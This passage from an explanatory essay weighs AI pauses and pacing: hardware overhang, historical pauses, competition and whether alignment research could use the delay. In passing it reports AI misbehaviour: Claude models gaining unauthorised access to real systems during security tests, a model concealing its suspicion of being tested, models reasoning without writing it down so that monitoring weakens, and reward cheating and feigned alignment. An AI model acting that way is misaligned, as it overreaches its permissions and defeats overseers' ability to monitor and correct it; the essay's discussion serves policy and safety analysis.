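Christiano's recent position fits this change. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that a later slowdown would have serious drawbacks because powerful models or the techniques behind them would probably leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the aim as a pause until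 both security and alignment are ready.

This is compatible with what he said in 2023, since the valuable later years may have arrived. But if chip deliveries continued during such a pause, they would create a hardware overhang. The size of its effect would depend on how suddenly the pause ended.

### Pauses in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhang in the history of other technologies. He checked several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of sudden progress, for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then a burst of growth that better inputs had made possible.

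The land speed record came closest to making up a delay. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. The record was broken in 1947, but rapid progress did not resume until 1963, when a car with a jet engine first broke it. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. From 1963 the record rose very quickly for two years, but it stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

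Optical cables also fell behind their trend and then caught up, but they fell behind because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because of an outside restraint. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was an outside restraint that ended suddenly. Heninger couldn't find usable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had become much cheaper.

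One reader proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. Treaties limited battleships until 1936 while aircraft kept improving, and during the Second World War, by the reader's count, the United States increased its aircraft carrier strength about eightfold. Heninger found a pattern like overhang in the tonnage of the American navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in that of any other great power. A naval historian then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. The historian also pointed out that a war with Japan would have led the United States to build a lot of ships anyway. The case is nearly useless as evidence because nobody can separate the effect of the treaties from that of the war.

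Heninger suggested some reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction all at once. In 1974 American scientists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. And if the restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, the inputs improve more slowly too.

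His search suggests that a pause is unlikely to end suddenly, but it included hardly any cases in which one did, so it can't show how fast AI would recover from such a pause.

AI might also be different because its main input, chips, improves on its own, much as racing cars had almost no effect on the market for jet engines. Nvidia sold graphics cards for games before it sold them for AI, and companies would still buy chips during a pause to run the models they already had. But AI has become a dominant buyer of advanced memory and packaging, so chipmakers would be affected if its demand stopped growing. How much they would lose depends on what the pause covered. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, and only part of that for training, so a ban on large training runs might leave most demand in place, at least for a while.

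### Whether a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in a 2023 debate. Most proposals at the time would have stopped large training runs but not the development of better chips. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, AI systems become 16 times as fast after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Existing models would also get stronger, because cheaper compute lets a model try many answers and check its own work. Lifting the pause all at once would make all the new hardware available for training, and capabilities might jump. Belrose thought lifting it gradually would help but not fully solve the problem, because the hardware developers could legally use for training would still improve unusually fast.

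Belrose also doubted that governments would carry out a pause well, and argued that if only some countries took part, research would move to the others. *We're not ready* describes a similar "partial pause" that temporarily bans large training runs but not better methods or more chips, followed by an "unpause".

The hardware figures are less alarming when compared with the growth of training runs. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so a 16-fold gain from better chips equals only two years' growth. After a ten-year pause, that gain alone would leave developers eight years behind the compute they would otherwise have had. Two years' growth in one jump could still be dangerous, but it would come much later than the same growth without a pause.

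Critics said that nearly all supporters of a pause wanted to use it to set up international rules, not simply let it end. Those rules would allow only systems that developers could show to be safe. Belrose answered that the international agreement would probably never come, so a pause meant to lead to one could end up local and temporary anyway.

A LessWrong essay from August 2023 argued that a pause would weaken nearly every input to AI progress. With less demand from AI developers, chipmakers would invest less, researchers would do less and fewer people would enter the field. The essay treated the 2023 chip shortage as a sign of how cautiously manufacturers expand. Much of the lost work would have to be done in sequence, so developers couldn't make up for it quickly once the pause ended. The essay also questioned whether a rebound after the pause would lose any useful time. If progress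 near the end would be fast even without a pause, a rebound would make things worse only if it were faster still.

One commenter accepted this reasoning for a thorough pause on AI research, but not for a ban on only the largest training runs, which he considered more realistic. He thought such a ban would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem, because chips and methods would improve almost as fast as before. Others attributed the shortage to physical limits on how fast anyone can build, or to Nvidia's monopoly, rather than to caution. TSMC's long building times and its distrust of customers' forecasts suggest that physical limits and caution both contribute.

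Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, disagree that constant progress keeps change gradual. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might discover new methods and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand AIs, all smarter than humans and thinking thousands of times faster. Even without a pause, there is an overhang when training ends. Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so the company can then use those chips to run a great many copies.

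They also think researchers are too far from knowing how to align a superintelligence for early work with stronger models to solve the problem. They note that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then hurried to build far more computing hardware. His actions are evidence of how seriously he took the argument, but they don't show whether it is right.

Others worry that progress would never recover. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever* that only better chips and rising investment drive AI progress, and that investment depends on momentum. In this view, a pause would scare off investors and leave only the slow improvement of chips. With chips improving 1.4 times a year, training runs would take about four years to grow as much as they now do in one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,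 lists both an explosive rebound and a temporary ban that becomes permanent in practice among the ways a pause could go wrong, though the same pause couldn't lead to both.

### Slower progress without a stop

Overhang is less of a problem if development never stops. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. He sees pacing as a choice of speed, which governments can adjust as they become more or less comfortable with the risks. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible. If talks with China then failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. The pause would then end gradually, unless the United States were nearly level with China and had to hurry.

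Ending the waiting periods discussed earlier would make few new models available. If a government suddenly abolished a 60-day wait, developers could start using only the models they had finished in the previous 60 days. The delay from earlier waits would remain, because each had already slowed the research behind the next model. By contrast, Anthropic would make up almost all of its six-week training delay, according to Lifland.

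A limit on research compute could leave a larger overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move chips from improving AI to serving customers and doing safety research, with independent auditors checking that they do. They roughly estimate that capping the share of compute used to improve capabilities at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In one of their illustrations, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Revenue from customers lets the company keep buying chips. But if the cap ended, the company could move the chips back and have 3.4 times as much compute for research almost at once. With the elasticity of 0.4 used earlier, research effort would jump by about 60 per cent.

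Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can risk losing some of its research lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If China caught up, the United States could put more of its chips back into research and pull ahead again. Parrack also suggests that pacing might cause no delay at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That is true only if a slower pace would have prevented those setbacks, and nobody knows whether it would have.

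### Fewer competitors

A delay caused by weaker rivalry would probably be made up less fully than one caused by a pause or a cap. If companies buy fewer chips because they are less afraid of losing, chipmakers build fewer factories, and the chips needed to catch up won't exist when competition returns. There is also no law to repeal and no set date when everyone may start again.

For example, suppose the stock of AI chips triples each year with strong rivalry and doubles with weak rivalry. After three years, the possibilities are:

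| What happens | Chips compared with the start | Lasting shortfall if full competition then resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry throughout | 27 times | None |
| Training stops but chip orders continue | 27 times | None |
| Rivalry weakens and chip orders fall | 8 times | About 13 months of growth |

The table covers only chips. A real training freeze would also slow research and probably reduce orders, so developers wouldn't make up the whole delay. But after a period of weak rivalry, the shortfall in chips would remain even if everyone wanted to race again. To close it, chipmakers would have to increase supply faster than they would have with strong rivalry all along.

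Whether a delay would be made up depends on why there are fewer competitors. If one company closes and sells its chips to the others, the total number of chips doesn't change, and the others may soon make up much of any delay. If several developers merge, the merged company may keep ordering as many chips as they did separately. Hardware accumulates more slowly only if total orders fall, so someone who thinks rivalry has little effect on spending should expect neither a long delay nor much of an overhang.

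Weak rivalry could still leave ideas unused. With fewer teams looking for improvements, a new competitor might find several easy ones quickly, and its success could restart the race. That competitor could also buy chips that other industries had been using. AI Impacts notes that a sudden increase in funding can make training runs grow quickly without a pause beforehand.

Making up a delay was easier when AI was a small business. Around 2020 a company could increase its training budget many times over and buy existing chips made for other uses. By 2026 the largest companies had little cash to spare, and memory was scarce. A newcomer could still outbid the others for chips, but the leading companies as a group would have to wait for new factories.

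## Whether alignment research could use the extra time

A lasting delay makes AI safer only if it is long enough, it comes when safety research can get results, and somebody spends the time on safety. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly distinguishes between holding capabilities back, making progress on safety, and evaluating risks. Weaker competition might hold capabilities back without helping with the other two.

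### Spending a lead on caution

A developer that is six months ahead can spend almost six months on extra safety work and still come first. In November 2026, Anthropic held the record alone for about a week. Weaker rivals would therefore give the leader more time for safety work, even if they did not affect the pace of progress.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that the further the United States is ahead of China, the less reason it has to race, so speeding up now could allow it to go more slowly later. They think the best time to slow down is between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is especially valuable.

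They doubt it would work out so neatly. If China answered an American merger with one of its own, the lead could stay the same or shrink. If Americans had accepted the merger to beat China, pausing at the crucial time might also be politically harder, even with a longer lead. And teams inside the merged project could still race each other.

A company with a comfortable lead may also prefer to use it for something other than alignment research. In the study of processor makers, Intel would have charged higher prices and doubled its research spending without AMD. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion.

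Competition can even increase spending on safety. Forethought notes that rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish alignment research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. A company without rivals would not face the same pressure to hurry, but it would also lack these incentives.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 shows that a company can choose some caution even when it is barely ahead of its competitors. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the dozens of technical staff the company had already moved to safety work will stay there indefinitely. More than 100 others are now joining them. Both groups come from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Their new projects cover alignment, security,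 monitoring and safeguards, so only some of them will do alignment research.

Moving staff to alignment may help more than a six-week delay. Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers. If it delays its next model by six weeks and changes nothing else, it gains about 140 researcher-months of alignment work before the release. If it moves another 100 people to alignment for a year, it gains 1,200 researcher-months, and its capabilities research probably slows as well. The newcomers would need time to learn the field, but the difference is large.

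Anthropic has also made the restart conditional on satisfactory progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic itself judges that progress, so it can decide how strict the condition is. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, whereas Lifland's model implies that it would make up nearly all of it.

Rivals seem to limit how far Anthropic will go alone. Its waiting period is only 14 days, although Amodei recommends a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. The difference between 14 days and 60 is some of the best public evidence of how much caution competition prevents. The measure is imperfect because Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and a first small step, and might lengthen the period anyway.

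A government could require companies to spend the extra time on safety rather than trust them to do so. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the research they do with compute reserved for safety, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the results with every competitor, even though it alone had paid for the work. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5 per cent of compute and raising the share to perhaps 25 per cent once the rules work.

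The money companies spend on alignment may achieve little. In a 2022 discussion, Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 per cent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture expected 1 to 5 per cent, but he worried more that funders can't easily tell which alignment work is good.

### Early months and late months

Some safety work takes months no matter how good the models are. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company compared its automated system with reward programmes for outsiders that ran from April 20 to September 11, a period that a faster computer would not have shortened.

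New ideas can take much longer. Early researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, found single artificial neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field concluded that networks with too few neurons store unrelated concepts in the same ones, and built elaborate tools to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread this evidence and that researchers can understand most neurons directly. In newer image models, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, the field spent years solving the wrong problem, and more staff might only have built more of the same tools.

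AI assistance shortens such work only in part. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and programming and six months of waiting for results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes

$$\frac{6}{10}+6=6.6$$

months instead of 12. If it were all thinking and programming, it would take five weeks. Late in development, a month may therefore be worth ten of today's months for some projects and barely more than one for others.

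Other work needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Models in 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can study. Anthropic's staff found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, a problem nobody could have investigated in a model too weak to notice a test.

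This is why many people would rather have extra months late than now. The AI Futures Project argues that going too fast is more dangerous near the end, and that smarter AIs can help with both alignment and governance. In its view, a fixed limit on research compute has the disadvantage that most of the time gained comes while models are still fairly weak. Christiano also assumed in his half-year argument that later time is worth more.

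Later research can also study models that are more like the ones people fear. Alfour worried that methods that work in the laboratory would fail once a model could keep notes and use tools, because it might store part of its reasoning outside its own network, where interpretability tools wouldn't find it. Christiano was more hopeful. He thought researchers could almost certainly study in advance how models cheat to obtain rewards, and gave a better than even chance that they could do the same for models that only pretend to be aligned, if that problem arises. If he is right, early months are more useful than Alfour's view implies, though later ones could still be better.

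A slowdown saved for later may never happen. The AI Futures Project would prefer aggressive pacing to happen roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering. By the time everyone agrees that this has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. Agreement could easily come late, since people still dispute what caused the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

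Verification may get harder too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. Inspectors would enforce it by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. The paper warns that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will be too widespread, or that AI will be improving itself too fast, for this to work.

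The choice can be put as a rough calculation. If a late month is worth *v* early months, and the chance of actually getting it is *p*, waiting is better when

$$pv>1$$

If a month of slowdown late in AI development is worth three early ones, waiting is better only if the chance of arranging the later slowdown is above one in three. But slowing down now can raise that chance, because it sets a precedent and gives officials and auditors practice. The AI Futures Project's members all favour moderate pacing immediately to gain that practice. Some think aggressive pacing today would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good.

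An early slowdown would normally use up part of the American lead over China. But if American companies can't yet stop spies from stealing their models, racing ahead may just give China stronger models. If companies used the slowdown to improve security, the United States could have a larger lead later, when a lead is most useful.

### How much time is enough

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, partly because he considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. In his second essay, he argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model and whether it will hold the model back. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other, carelessly built AI.

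Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project think that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. They want high confidence that a superintelligent AI will be aligned, and don't believe the field is a year or two from that, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to have AI speed up safety research. They would still use a shorter period if that were all they could get. In an example meant only to show orders of magnitude, the group supposes that a full-speed transition carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that American regulation could lower this to around 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead of China. Amodei might fairly call that a great reduction, but 40 per cent is still very far from a small risk, so part of the disagreement is about what level of risk to aim for.

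Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose halting AI progress until alignment is solved, which they think could take decades. They base this estimate on how little anyone understands about trained models. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust its inner workings to give it a chosen goal. Developers also haven't solved what the group considers much easier problems, such as stopping users from persuading models to break their rules. These are good reasons to doubt that a year would be enough, but they help little in estimating whether alignment would take ten years or forty.

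At the other end are people who think current methods are nearly adequate. In this view, developers mostly need to apply known practices well, such as testing, monitoring and securing their models, so a few months of better practice might be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that someone who believes this would think Anthropic could solve the remaining problems. In a later post, Mowshowitz attributes much the same view to Amodei, calling it a belief in operational excellence and moderate caution. Mowshowitz rejects it as a plan for superintelligence but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

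The security incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, partly because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, which better practice can fix, and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards but hadn't solved them.

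Recent research has moved quickly where the goal was clear. Anthropic met its goal for testing its weapons filters on October 6, almost three months early. That work was against misuse, though, and success was easy to define. Progress in reading models' internal states is more relevant to alignment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for training one model to put another's internal activity into words and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. A closer reconstruction means the description must have captured more of the activity. The researchers published the method in May, after using it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. That check revealed the model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested.

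By December Anthropic was using tools of this kind in monitors for models in everyday use. On December 3 its interpretability team announced that it had shifted its main effort from fully explaining neural networks to work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company increasingly needs interpretability to catch and investigate misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

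So an extra year could be enough to take a useful tool from an idea to daily use, but it would be much less likely to produce the full understanding that two leading teams no longer treat as their main goal. Cammarata's hypothesis could change that if it holds up when other people test it.

Alignment researchers also have to keep up with the models. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning without writing it down than its predecessors. The new monitors partly make up for the loss, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. If capabilities advanced more slowly, researchers would lose less of their ability to monitor models each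 month, a benefit that counting extra researcher-months leaves out.

### What fewer competitors could supply

The earlier calculations give a rough idea of how much time weaker competition might provide:

| Change | Delay at the frontier |
|---|---|
| One of two level leaders stops and the other carries on | Almost none |
| Developers lose the 10 to 36 per cent of compute that rivalry might add | 19 days to 2 months |
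| AI chips double instead of tripling for one year | Almost 3 months |
| AI chips double instead of tripling for three years | About 10 months |

The figures for slower chip growth use the same assumptions as the earlier calculations and leave out any further slowdown from AI doing less of the research. Nobody knows whether weaker rivalry would reduce chip growth by this much. If AI automates research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the shortfall won't have three years to build up.

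People who think current methods are nearly adequate could find two or three months valuable. Ten months would be close to the lower end of what Amodei wants. None of these delays comes near the many years Lifland thinks necessary, let alone decades.

A leader with weaker rivals could add time by slowing down while it is ahead, and it could wait to do so until the extra months are most useful. But even a sole American developer would still have to compete with China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and estimates that China, with less to copy, would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Scher and colleagues put it at around six months. If the developer were willing to slow down and the longest estimate were right, this could provide the first of Amodei's one or two years. Both groups look to an agreement that includes China for any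 time beyond that.
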